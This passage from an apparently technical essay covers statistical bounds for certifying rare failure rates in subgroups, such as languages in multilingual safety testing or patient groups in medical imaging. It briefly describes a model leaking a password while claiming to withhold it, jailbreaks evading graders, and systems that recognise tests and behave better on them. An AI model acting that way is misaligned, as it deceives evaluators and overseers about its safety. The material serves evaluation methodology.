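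Even that may be much too low. The grader had flagged 90 of the 200 sampled responses (45%) as failures, but only about 4% of all responses from the two models, so the sample was far from random. The human found 23 failures among the 110 responses the grader had not flagged. If the same proportion held for all of Qwen's unflagged responses, the grader would have caught only about a quarter of Qwen's failures, and the bound would be about 4%. A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses overstates a grader's sensitivity, because the unflagged responses, which contain the misses, far outnumber the flagged ones in real test sets.

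A more direct check is to have people read a random sample of the subgroup's own responses. If they read 100 and find no failures, the bound is 2.95% however poor the automated grader is, as long as the readers miss no failures.

### Grader accuracy by language

Sensitivity can differ between subgroups, so the same number of clean tests can give different bounds. If a grader catches 95% of failures in English and 60% in Swahili, 300 clean tests in each language give bounds of 1.0% for English and 1.7% for Swahili.

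Few researchers have measured this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mention using a language model as a grader. Only 33 of those used one in multilingual work or in languages with little training data, and the survey reports a tendency to trust the graders too much in these settings.

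Vij and colleagues compared a grader with human annotators in all ten languages they studied. The two disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), and at most 5% of the time in four languages. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted. In one French test, the password was "Delta012". The model said it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it wasn't "Delta012", and the grader recorded this as a successful defence. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were tested, so the grader's sensitivity probably varies by category as well as by language. Most languages had few annotators, and some of the disagreement may be human error.

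Other checks are more encouraging. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared two graders with humans on 3,840 responses in ten languages. On average, GPT-5 agreed with the humans 93.4% of the time and Qwen-Guard 92.6%. *IndicSafe* (2026) had bilingual reviewers check 5% of about 60,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

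None of these figures is q. If 1% of responses are failures, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with humans 99% of the time but catches no failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that raw agreement overstates how consistent graders are when one label dominates, as "safe" does in any nearly clean subgroup. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still combines misses and false alarms in one number. For a clean subgroup, the useful figure is the share of human-confirmed failures in that language that the grader caught. Getting enough failures to measure it usually means taking them from a weaker model's responses.

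Comparing totals gives even weaker evidence. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), humans labelled 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. The totals are close, but GPT-4o's misses and false alarms may have cancelled out.

The same paper shows another way a language can end up with fewer usable tests. GPT-4o labelled 94 of 311 Swahili responses from a small Llama model "invalid", meaning neither safe nor unsafe, and none of the 314 English ones. If all the other Swahili responses had been safe, the bound would be 0.96% with the invalid ones counted as passes and 1.4% with them left out. Counting them as passes is defensible for a claim about this model's harmful output, but it gives the model credit for being incoherent, and a model with better Swahili would lose that credit. Researchers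 differ in how they count such responses. In the first of his studies, Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and it made up 6.1 of the 7.8 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater later counted pure gibberish as a pass.

### Tests in the wrong subgroup

Errors in subgroup labels raise the bound much as missed failures do. If only a fraction r of the tests labelled Swahili are really in Swahili, the failure rate among all the tests with that label is at least r × p_g, so dividing the bound by r corrects for the wrong labels. For the 300 tests from 12 templates, with ρ = 0.1, a grader that catches 76% of failures and labels that are 95% correct, the bound is 2.0%/(0.76 × 0.95), or about 2.8%.

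This division assumes that the correctly labelled tests are typical of the subgroup. If a language detector labels every mixed Swahili-English message as English, the Swahili tests contain no mixed messages, so their result puts no upper bound on the failure rate for mixed messages.

A label can also fit the prompt but not the claim it is used to support. Vij and colleagues' Cantonese prompts rarely got Cantonese answers. One model replied entirely in English to 50% of them, entirely in Mandarin to 42%, and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 7%. Zero failures on these prompts would be some evidence about safety for people who write in Cantonese, but almost none about harmful text in Cantonese. Hazard labels have the same problem. One of the copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, where the annotators judged the answers. Reproducing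 the poem could not be a violation under Canadian rules, so the prompt added one to n_g but could not produce a failure.

Whoever assigns the category labels should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they can move a failure on an ambiguous prompt to a neighbouring category, leaving the original category with zero failures.

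## How many tests a subgroup needs

The earlier sections covered what a finished test set can support. A planner starts instead from the claim, fixes the tolerated failure rate, and then works out how many tests without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate below that level, how often a good system would pass, and where the tests should come from.

### Choosing the tolerated rate

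The tolerated rate p* depends on how much harm each failure does and how often people will use the system, so statistics alone can't determine it. A bound of 1% allows 10,000 failures in a million uses. If a bank's assistant handles 50,000 Swahili requests a month and the bank can tolerate five wrong transfers a month, p* is 0.01%.

When the harm from a failure and the benefit from a success can be measured in the same units, the break-even failure rate is the upper limit for p*. Suppose a failure does 500 times as much harm as a successful use does good. The system then does more good than harm only if its failure rate is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

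Allowing the same total number of failures in every subgroup permits a higher failure rate in the smaller ones. Fifty failures a year is a rate of 0.005% for a language with a million uses and 0.5% for a language with 10,000, so each user of the smaller language faces a hundred times the risk. It seems fairer to calculate p* twice, once from the total number of failures and once from the risk that a single user would accept, and to plan for the lower figure.

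The number of clean tests needed depends on how low a failure rate they have to show. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) gives the example of 100 clean tests, which are enough for someone who only needs to know that the rate is below 10%. But many manufacturers now have defect rates of about 3.4 per million, and showing that a rate is below that level would take about 881,000 clean tests.

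Setting p* before testing matters because someone who has already seen 100 clean tests will find it easy to believe that 3% was tolerable all along.

### The number of clean tests

For a single subgroup with no correction, the earlier sample-size formula for Bonferroni reduces to

n_g = ln α / ln(1 − p*)

rounded up to a whole number. Manufacturers call this the success-run theorem. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail inspection, and gives the example of 59 samples for 95% reliability. The table adds the requirement for each subgroup when the tester applies a Bonferroni correction for 10 or 100 of them.

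| Tolerated rate (p*) | One subgroup | Each of 10, corrected | Each of 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 149 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 | 377 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 | 7,598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 52,981 | 76,006 |

The number of tests needed depends far more on p* than on the correction for multiple comparisons. Dividing p* by ten multiplies the number of tests by ten, while correcting for 100 subgroups instead of 10 increases it by less than half.

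These figures assume independent tests and a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches 76% of failures, a claim that the failure rate is below 1% needs 393 clean tests instead of 299. Tests that share templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

The two small percentages in the formula are easy to swap. Collins (2010) swaps them in the summary of *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide for statisticians, when he writes that 29 tests without a failure establish 95% reliability with 90% confidence. That would take 45 tests. Twenty-nine are enough for 90% reliability with 95% confidence, as in his worked calculation later in the guide.

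Estimating a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below a limit. By McGrath and Burke's figures, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value with Wilson's interval takes about 25,000 tests, roughly eight times the 2,995 clean tests that put the bound below 0.1%. Showing an improvement is a different task. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean tests to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%.

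The rarest failures require an impractical number of tests. Kaur gives 100,000 independent tests as an example of the most a laboratory could run. If all of them passed, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.003%. For harms that may be too rare for such a test set to detect, Kaur thinks the field should look for other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

One option is a harder test. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful campaign would then give as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark is used to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate the real figures from models already known to be safe or unsafe. The result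 would be evidence about whether the model is safe, but it would not give the model's failure rate in ordinary use.

### The chance that a good subgroup passes

Requiring 299 clean tests protects users from a bad system, but it can also reject a good one. A subgroup with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 299 only 74% of the time. If a claim depends on 20 such subgroups all being clean, the chance falls to 0.25%, so the plan would almost certainly reject a system that is good enough in every subgroup.

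An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. Quality engineers use it to choose the sample size together with the number of failures allowed, as *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a bad batch and the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a good one. According to the chapter, factories conventionally set the consumer's risk at 10% and the producer's risk at 5%.

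A plan that allows no failures makes the producer's risk hard to control. For a subgroup to pass 299 tests 95% of the time, its true failure rate must be 0.017% or lower, about 1/58 of the tolerated 1%. That ratio is nearly the same for any small p*, because requiring more clean tests lowers both rates by about the same factor.

### Allowing some failures

A plan can instead allow a fixed number of failures if it requires more tests. For a tolerated rate of 1%, the exact bound for test sets with failures gives 473 tests for a plan that allows one failure and 628 for a plan that allows two.

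| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Passes at a true rate of 0.5% | Passes at 0.1% | All 20 subgroups pass at 0.1% | True rate that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% | 0.25% | 0.017% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% | 18% | 0.075% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% | 59% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% | 85% | 0.18% |

The column for 20 subgroups is for a tester who certifies all of them or none, so each can use the full 5% level. Allowing three failures per subgroup instead of none raises the total from 5,980 tests to 15,460, and the chance that a good system passes in every subgroup from almost nothing to 85%. A tester who wants to certify whichever of the 20 subgroups pass must correct for multiple comparisons, and each subgroup then needs 597 tests if no failures are allowed or 818 if one is.

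The tester must decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans 299 clean tests, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to reach 473, the number required when one failure is allowed. A system with a true failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its chance of wrongly passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester would also continue to 628 tests after a second failure, that chance rises to 9.3%.

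A second round of testing is legitimate if the plan includes it from the start. For example, the tester could run 350 tests and certify the subgroup if none fail. If exactly one fails, the tester runs 164 more, all of which must pass. A system with a 1% failure rate passes this plan less than 5% of the time. A system with a 0.1% failure rate passes 91% of the time and needs about 390 tests on average, compared with 473 for the one-round plan that allows one failure.

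*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a similar example for a batch of 1,000 parts, in which testing up to two rounds of 88 parts carries virtually the same risk for the customer as testing a single sample of 134. According to the chapter, two-round plans are hard to use when each test takes days. Automated tests of a language model don't have this problem, but tests that experts grade by hand may.

Allowing a failure makes sense when a single one is tolerable, such as a wrong answer about opening hours. Allowing one has little point if it would make the developers change the system, because the changed system would need a new set of tests anyway.

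### Random and targeted sampling

All these numbers count tests inside the subgroup, and finding enough cases from the subgroup can take much more work than running the tests. If a subgroup makes up 1% of cases, 29,900 random draws give it 299 tests on average, but nearly half the time they give it fewer. To be 95% sure of at least 299, the tester needs about 32,800 random draws, compared with 299 when sampling directly from the subgroup.

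deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calls this a price list for regulators. Under random sampling, the total audit is at least the number of tests the subgroup needs divided by its share, so a guarantee for a subgroup with a 1% share costs a hundred times the subgroup's own audit. His subgroup figure also includes the chance of passing. If a subgroup with a true rate of 0.1% should pass a 1% limit at least 90% of the time, it needs 473 tests, and the whole audit needs at least 47,300.

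deVadoss adds that an overall audit of ordinary size is no evidence at all about such a subgroup. Dividing the overall bound by the share shows that this is right for 299 clean tests, which leave the subgroup's bound near 100%, but too strong for 3,000, which lower it to about 10%.

Random sampling takes many more tests than quotas only when a subgroup is much rarer than the others. If 100 subgroups have a 1% share each, about 35,900 random draws give every subgroup at least 299 tests with 95% probability. That is only 20% more than the 29,900 needed with quotas.

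Finding a subgroup's inputs often takes less work than scoring them. A tester with a log of real requests can run a language detector over 32,800 of them, pick out the 300 or so in Swahili, and score only those. The tests are still random draws from the subgroup's traffic, as the bound requires. Having someone write prompts to fill a quota takes even less work, but the bound then applies only to the kind of prompts that person writes.

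Drawing tests from real traffic also helps if the system can recognise tests and behave better on them. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose which live requests to examine, commit to the list in encrypted form before the requests arrive, and reveal it afterwards, so that the system can't tell which requests will be examined. This works only if someone can judge the outcomes after the fact.

### What equal allocation costs the overall claim

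Giving every subgroup the same number of tests makes sense when each one needs its own claim, but it weakens the claim about the whole. Suppose ten subgroups have 300 clean tests each, and one of them accounts for half of all use. That subgroup could have a failure rate of 0.99%, which would make the overall rate 0.50% even if the other nine never failed. If the 3,000 clean tests had been drawn at random from actual use, the overall bound would be 0.10%.

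Allocating tests in proportion to use restores the 0.10% bound on the overall failure rate but loosens the bounds on the small subgroups. The large subgroup gets 1,500 tests. If the others share the remaining use equally, each gets about 167 tests, and zero failures in that many tests bounds its failure rate at 1.8%.

To support both claims, the planner calculates two test counts for each subgroup and uses the larger. The subgroup's own claim needs about 3/p* tests. The overall claim needs about 3 × s_g divided by the tolerated overall rate, where s_g is the subgroup's share of use. This second count comes from solving Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for fixed quotas for the number of tests. With limits of 1% for each subgroup and 0.1% overall, the large subgroup needs about 1,500 tests and the other nine need 299 each. The total is about 4,200, so supporting both claims takes 40% more tests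 than supporting either alone.

### A study with zero errors in 42 cases

In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (November 2026), Li and Yu met most of these constraints at once. They worked with classifiers that assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses for a medical image. A policy turns those probabilities into a list of plausible diagnoses and a recommended action. They were concerned with harmful actions in severe cases, such as sending a melanoma to routine follow-up, so only severe cases count as tests.

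They used three public image collections:

- In chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, the severe cases were COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, and the harmful action was to do nothing.
- In ISIC 2019, a set of close-up photographs of skin lesions, the severe cases were melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, and the harmful action was routine follow-up.
- In the third setting, Li and Yu trained a classifier on one set of retinal photographs (EyePACS) and recalibrated it on another (APTOS). The severe cases were the two worst grades of diabetic eye disease, and the harmful action was a routine repeat screening.

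Their method favours policies that avoid harmful actions when a severe diagnosis looks likely. Over ten random splits of the calibration data, harmful actions on severe chest cases fell from 4.68% with an existing method that lacks this preference to 0.54% with theirs. Their method also led to more unnecessary treatment and testing, and roughly tripled the average modelled cost of a decision.

Li and Yu then asked which claims the data could support at tolerated rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. They used 1% as their main reference because of research on how much risk emergency doctors accept when sending home patients with chest pain. Five clinicians endorsed the three limits. The 1% limit may not suit skin cancer, because missing a skin cancer differs from missing a heart attack in both consequences and urgency.

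The method produces many candidate policies, and Li and Yu picked the final one using the same safety data they had used to test it. They therefore divided the 5% error level among every test of every candidate. In the skin study, they ran four tests on each of 336 policies: one of whether its list contained the true diagnosis often enough, one of its error rate for all severe cases together, and one for each of the two cancers. That makes 1,344 tests, each at a level of 0.0037%.

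The global claim passed at 5%, and so did the claim for melanoma, which had 302 cases. The policy made no errors on the 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but the corrected upper bound for that subgroup was 21.6%, so Li and Yu refused the claim. (By comparison, Hoeffding's bound at the same level was 34.8%.)

The claim fails even without the correction. With 42 clean cases, the uncorrected bound is 6.9%, which is above 5%, and supporting the claim would take at least 59 clean cases. A policy with a true error rate of 5% would get through 42 cases without an error 12% of the time.

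Most of the increase from 6.9% to 21.6% came from correcting for the number of policies. Correcting one policy for its four tests gives 9.9%. Li and Yu report in an appendix that correcting for 336 policies but not for the four tests gives 18.9%. There were only two subgroups, but someone who reads only the corrected bound might attribute the increase to the number of subgroups.

The global certificate only loosely limited the error rate for patients with this cancer. They made up 42 of the 344 severe cases (12%), so their error rate could be as high as 41% even with an overall rate below 5%.

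Li and Yu also publish the number of severe cases that the global claim would need if there were no errors. The table adds the error level for each test and the number of cases needed without correction.

| Setting | Candidate policies | Error level per test | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2,394 | 0.00042% | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
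| Skin lesions | 336 | 0.0037% | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retinal photographs | 126 | 0.0099% | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |
| One claim, no correction | 1 | 5% | – | 299 | 149 | 59 |

No setting had enough cases to support an error bound of 1%, or even 2%. The chest and skin studies had enough for a 5% bound, and both passed. The chest policy's bound was 4.69%, even though it made two errors in its 366 cases.

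The retinal study failed at 5% for a different reason than squamous-cell carcinoma did. It had no errors in 65 severe cases, which would have passed with an uncorrected bound of 4.5%, but correcting for 126 policies with four tests each raised the bound to 13.2%. A single policy with the same four tests would still have needed 86 severe cases without an error to pass.

Reducing the number of candidates before testing therefore helps a lot when cases are scarce. For the chest X-rays, a shortlist of one lowers the number of cases needed for a 1% error bound from 1,233 to 459. But the shortlist may leave out better candidates. The single policy that Li and Yu shortlisted using separate data made four errors in the 366 cases, twice as many as the policy they found by testing the whole family.

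Testing squamous-cell carcinoma needed either more cases or a different division of the existing ones. With the full correction, a claim of 5% requires 199 clean cases. The safety data contained about 1,700 skin images, 42 of them of this cancer, so collecting 199 at random would take about 8,000 images. If one policy had been chosen beforehand, 86 clean cases would have been enough. The calibration data probably contained about 126 cases, because Li and Yu divided each diagnosis evenly among three sets and used only one for the safety tests.

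When a policy's claim fails, Li and Yu still report how the policy performed, but they label the result as descriptive. This keeps the result for squamous-cell carcinoma available without presenting it as a guarantee.

### Fixed minimum group sizes

Many evaluations avoid these calculations by setting a minimum size and leaving out any group below it. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports how often a model selects members of a group only if the group has at least 100 test records, and reports error rates only if the group also has at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95% for 100 records and 9.5% for 30.

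A minimum is also unreliable if it counts the wrong thing. The smallest racial group in that audit's diabetes data had 31 hospital stays that ended in readmission, just over the minimum, but these came from only 24 patients. Thirty-one tests without a failure would give a bound of 9.2%, but counting each patient only once raises it to 11.7%.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is software that compares a medical imaging model's performance across groups of patients. The user sets the minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine, and the software applies Holm's correction to its comparisons. In a test on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all the available cases where there were fewer. This makes rare combinations of label and group visible, but zero failures in 35 cases gives an upper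 bound of 8.2%, so no single combination of that size could support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%.

Leaving the choice open is sensible because the right minimum depends on the claim and the method. For zero failures it is about 3/p*, so a minimum of 30 tests fits a tolerated rate of 10%, but a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026), which tests search systems separately for each subject area, puts the minimum at roughly ln(e/δ)/α, where α is the tolerated rate and δ is the error level for each statement. For a tolerated rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level, that is 400 queries instead of 299.

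Comparing two groups' failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one group's rate. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of models that predict clinical risk, estimates that each group needs roughly 8,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates, though its simulation gives 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. A group of 308 is far too small for that comparison, but 308 tests without a failure would put its failure rate below 1%. *KAISEN* concludes that a single required size for all groups is unsuitable, and instead calculates the smallest gap that each comparison could detect.

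*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also replaces the cutoff with a curve. For each group size and overall rate of unfavourable decisions, the curve gives the lowest rate within the group that would count as evidence of a disadvantage. A report can then show how large a disadvantage could be detected in a group of 20, instead of leaving the group out.

Any minimum strict enough to be useful will exclude most combinations of attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, reports adequate statistical power for 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. If a report omits the small groups, readers can't see which patients least is known about. The report can instead give the count and the bound for every group, which takes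 no more space than a footnote about exclusions.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved. In its simulations, a 15-percentage-point gap was detectable in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. When more data can't be collected and there is reason to suspect harm, the paper recommends looking instead at how the system makes its decisions, which features it uses, and what its operators have documented. For a language with a dozen test prompts, that might mean checking whether the safety training included any text in that language.

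## Borrowing evidence from other subgroups

Some subgroups stay small because nobody can collect more cases. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, breaks down successful attacks by type of harm, and many of its subcategories contain only one to five test behaviours. Five tests with no failures give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. If the same system has passed thousands of tests in other subgroups, ignoring them seems wasteful. Dividing the overall bound by the subgroup's share uses those tests without assuming that subgroups are alike, but it helps little when the share is tiny. A tighter limit requires an assumption about which failure rates are plausible, and Bayesian methods express it as a probability distribution called the prior.

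### A prior for one clean subgroup

The prior is often a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is roughly equivalent to a + b earlier tests with a failures. After n tests with no failures, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n. If the prior was right, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the posterior's 95% quantile.

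| Prior | Limit after 10 clean tests | Limit after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact bound) | 25.9% | 0.994% |
| Uniform: a = 1, b = 1 | 23.8% | 0.990% |
| Jeffreys: a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 17.1% | 0.638% |
| Informative: a = 1, b = 99 | 2.7% | 0.748% |

The informative prior has a mean of 1% and counts as 99 clean tests. After 10 real clean tests, it makes the limit much lower, because 99 of the 109 tests behind the limit come from the prior. After 300 real clean tests, it lowers the limit by only a quarter.

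The gap between the uniform and Jeffreys limits also shrinks, from 6.7 percentage points after 10 tests to about 0.35 after 300, but it grows in relative terms. The Jeffreys limit is 28% lower than the uniform one after 10 tests and 36% lower after 300. Clean tests can outweigh b, the imaginary passes, but only real failures could outweigh a, the imaginary failures, so as clean tests accumulate the limit stays near 3/n with the uniform prior and 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior.

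Both of these priors are supposed to be non-informative, meaning that they should hardly affect the result, but Winkler and colleagues show that they can affect it strongly when there are no failures. By setting a and b to the same value between 0 and 1, an analyst can get any limit from almost zero to 23.8% after 10 clean tests. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three, and they recommend the uniform prior.

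### Whose prior should count

Winkler and colleagues instead argue that an analyst should be candid rather than conservative, by putting everything known into the prior and reporting the whole posterior. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the failure rate is above one half, which nobody believes about a drug that doctors are already giving to patients.

Their example is the new contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They suppose that, before the trial, an expert expected the new agent to have the same reaction rate as the old one, 0.15%, and was 95% sure that the new rate was below 0.75%. A beta distribution fitted to these two judgments gives a limit of 0.11% after the trial, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. If the expected rate stays the same but the prior is given the weight of one to 5,000 patients, the limit never exceeds 0.4%.

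Informative priors are open to bias because the person writing a safety claim often wants the system to pass. The informative prior in the table has a 95% limit of 2.98% before any testing, so a developer who tolerates 3% could certify the subgroup without testing it. A fitted prior can also contain beliefs that nobody stated. The prior fitted for the contrast agent implies about a two-in-three chance that the reaction rate is below one in a million. This comes from the shape of the beta distribution, not from either of the expert's judgments.

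Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, respond to the criticism that Bayesian analysis is subjective. They argue that it states its priors openly, so other researchers can criticise them, and they recommend checking what a prior implies before using it. This openness is a good reason to prefer a stated prior to a hidden one. But when a subgroup has no failures in only ten tests, a reader who rejects the prior can conclude almost nothing about its failure rate.

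Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a stricter method, called conservative Bayesian inference. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the most pessimistic result among all the priors that agree with them. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1% and states no other beliefs. For a tolerated rate of 1%, the worst prior puts 80% of its probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. Ten clean tests raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 1% from 80% to 81%, and 300 raise it to 98%. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives similar worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

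This seems the right standard for a safety claim, because confidence then comes from either the tests or a belief that someone has defended. Winkler and colleagues are right that a deliberately high estimate of a failure rate can mislead in later calculations, but overestimating the rate is safe when the claim is only that it falls below a limit.

### How partial pooling works

Analysts can estimate the prior from other subgroups instead of inventing it. A hierarchical model treats the subgroups' failure rates as random draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the results. It then moves each subgroup's observed rate towards the average. This is called partial pooling because it lies between analysing every subgroup separately and merging them all.

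Let m be the average rate, τ the standard deviation of the true rates across subgroups, and v the variance of a single test, which is about m(1 − m). A simple version of the estimate is

estimate for g = m + w_g × (observed rate in g − m)

w_g = τ² / (τ² + v/n_g)

The weight w_g is the fraction of the difference between a subgroup's observed failure rate and the average that is kept in the estimate. It depends on how large the real variation between subgroups, τ², is relative to the chance variation in a subgroup of that size, v/n_g. If the average failure rate is 5% and the spread between subgroups, τ, is 3 percentage points, a language with 20 tests and no failures gets a weight of 27% and an estimated failure rate of 3.6%. With 300 tests and no failures, the weight is 85% and the estimate is 0.75%. If the spread were zero, both languages would get an estimate of 5%.

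The model estimates τ from how much more the observed rates differ than chance would explain. If every subgroup had a 5% failure rate and 20 tests, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The model treats any variation beyond that as real differences between subgroups.

Luettgau and colleagues build their models on log-odds, which keep rates between 0 and 1, and put priors on the average and the spread. In one example, the prior for the spread between domains is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1. For rare failures, a spread of 0.1 means that 95% of subgroups have rates within about 22% of the typical rate. Their data outweighed this prior, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated accuracy was 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions.

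### Why clean results cannot show that subgroups are alike

When no subgroup has any failures, the observed rates are all zero, so there is no variation to measure. For any given average failure rate, this result is more likely when the subgroups differ, so it is not evidence that they are alike.

Suppose 20 subgroups have 30 tests each and the average failure rate is 1%. If every subgroup fails 1% of the time, the chance that all 600 tests pass is 0.24%. If instead each subgroup has a 1% chance of always failing and a 99% chance of never failing, the chance that all 600 pass is 0.99^20, or 82%. Failures are easier to miss when they are concentrated in a few subgroups because (1 − p)^n, the chance of passing n tests at failure rate p, is a convex function of p. Its average over unequal rates is therefore at least as high as its value at the average rate.

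To see what this does to a small subgroup, consider a model with 300 clean tests in each of nine languages and ten clean tests in Swahili. Assume that the ten failure rates come from a gamma distribution, which suits small positive rates, and let c be its standard deviation divided by its mean. The chance that a language passes n tests is then about

(1 + n × m × c²)^(−1/c²)

The narrow assumption in the table, c = 0.2, makes the languages nearly alike. Under the wide one, c = 2, most languages rarely fail and a few are much worse. The calculation takes a 97.5% upper bound on the average from the nine large languages, then a 97.5% limit for Swahili given that average and its own ten tests. If the assumed distribution is right, the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%.

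| | Narrow spread (c = 0.2) | Wide spread (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 2,700 tests pass if the average rate is 0.1% | 6.8% | 17% |
| Chance that all 2,700 tests pass if the average rate is 0.3% | 0.035% | 3.2% |
| Upper bound on the average rate | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| Limit for Swahili | 0.20% | 2.1% |

Swahili's own tests give a bound of 25.9%, and even the wide spread appears to lower it a great deal. The two assumptions give limits that differ by a factor of ten from the same test results. The narrow spread, which gives the lower limit, also makes those results less likely at either average. Its limit for Swahili would still be 0.20% without any Swahili tests.

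A few failures would help, because they show how unevenly failures are spread across subgroups. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014), a survey of methods for reliability engineers, lists hierarchical models among the standard ways to handle zero failures, and notes that even a few observed failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the prior.

Cross-validation, a common way to choose between statistical models, cannot show how much failure rates vary between subgroups here either. It leaves out some results and checks how well each model predicts them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, used a form of cross-validation to choose a hierarchical model over one that treated five tasks independently. That works when some attempts succeed and others fail. When there are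 no failures, the model that predicts the lowest failure rate always scores best, so cross-validation favours pooling whether or not the subgroups are alike.

### What existing methods have been tested on

Statisticians developed several of these methods for fairness audits, where failures are common. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) divided samples of 5,000 hospital stays by diabetes patients into 32 groups based on race, age and gender. One sample contained only six Hispanic women over 80. Their regression predicts a group's result from its separate attributes and clinical information, with an extra term for each exact combination of attributes. A penalty keeps most of these extra terms at zero unless the data support them. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw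 on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

Its estimates for groups of 25 or fewer were much closer to the truth than estimates made separately for each group, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without losing accuracy. For one measure, the share of readmitted patients that the model failed to flag, the tests found no variation between groups. Herlihy and colleagues warn that this result reflects small samples and is not definitive evidence of equal performance. Their warning applies even more strongly to subgroups with no failures.

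In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) also base each group's estimate partly on groups that share an attribute with it, and they use the data to set how much weight those groups get. Customers of the same AI model can also pool summaries of their evaluations, which made the estimates more accurate even with data from just one other customer. But the paper measured how close the estimates were to the truth, not whether upper bounds held.

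Neither method can handle a test set with no failures as it stands. Both estimate the chance variation in a single test from the data, and with no failures that estimate is zero, so SureMap has to divide by zero. The simpler pooling formula that Herlihy and colleagues used for comparison also fails, because its estimated spread is zero too and w_g becomes 0/0. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the results, has the same problem as León and Anderson's reweighting, because every resample of a test set with no failures also has no failures. This also rules out the hierarchical bootstrap that *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes for agents that operate computers.

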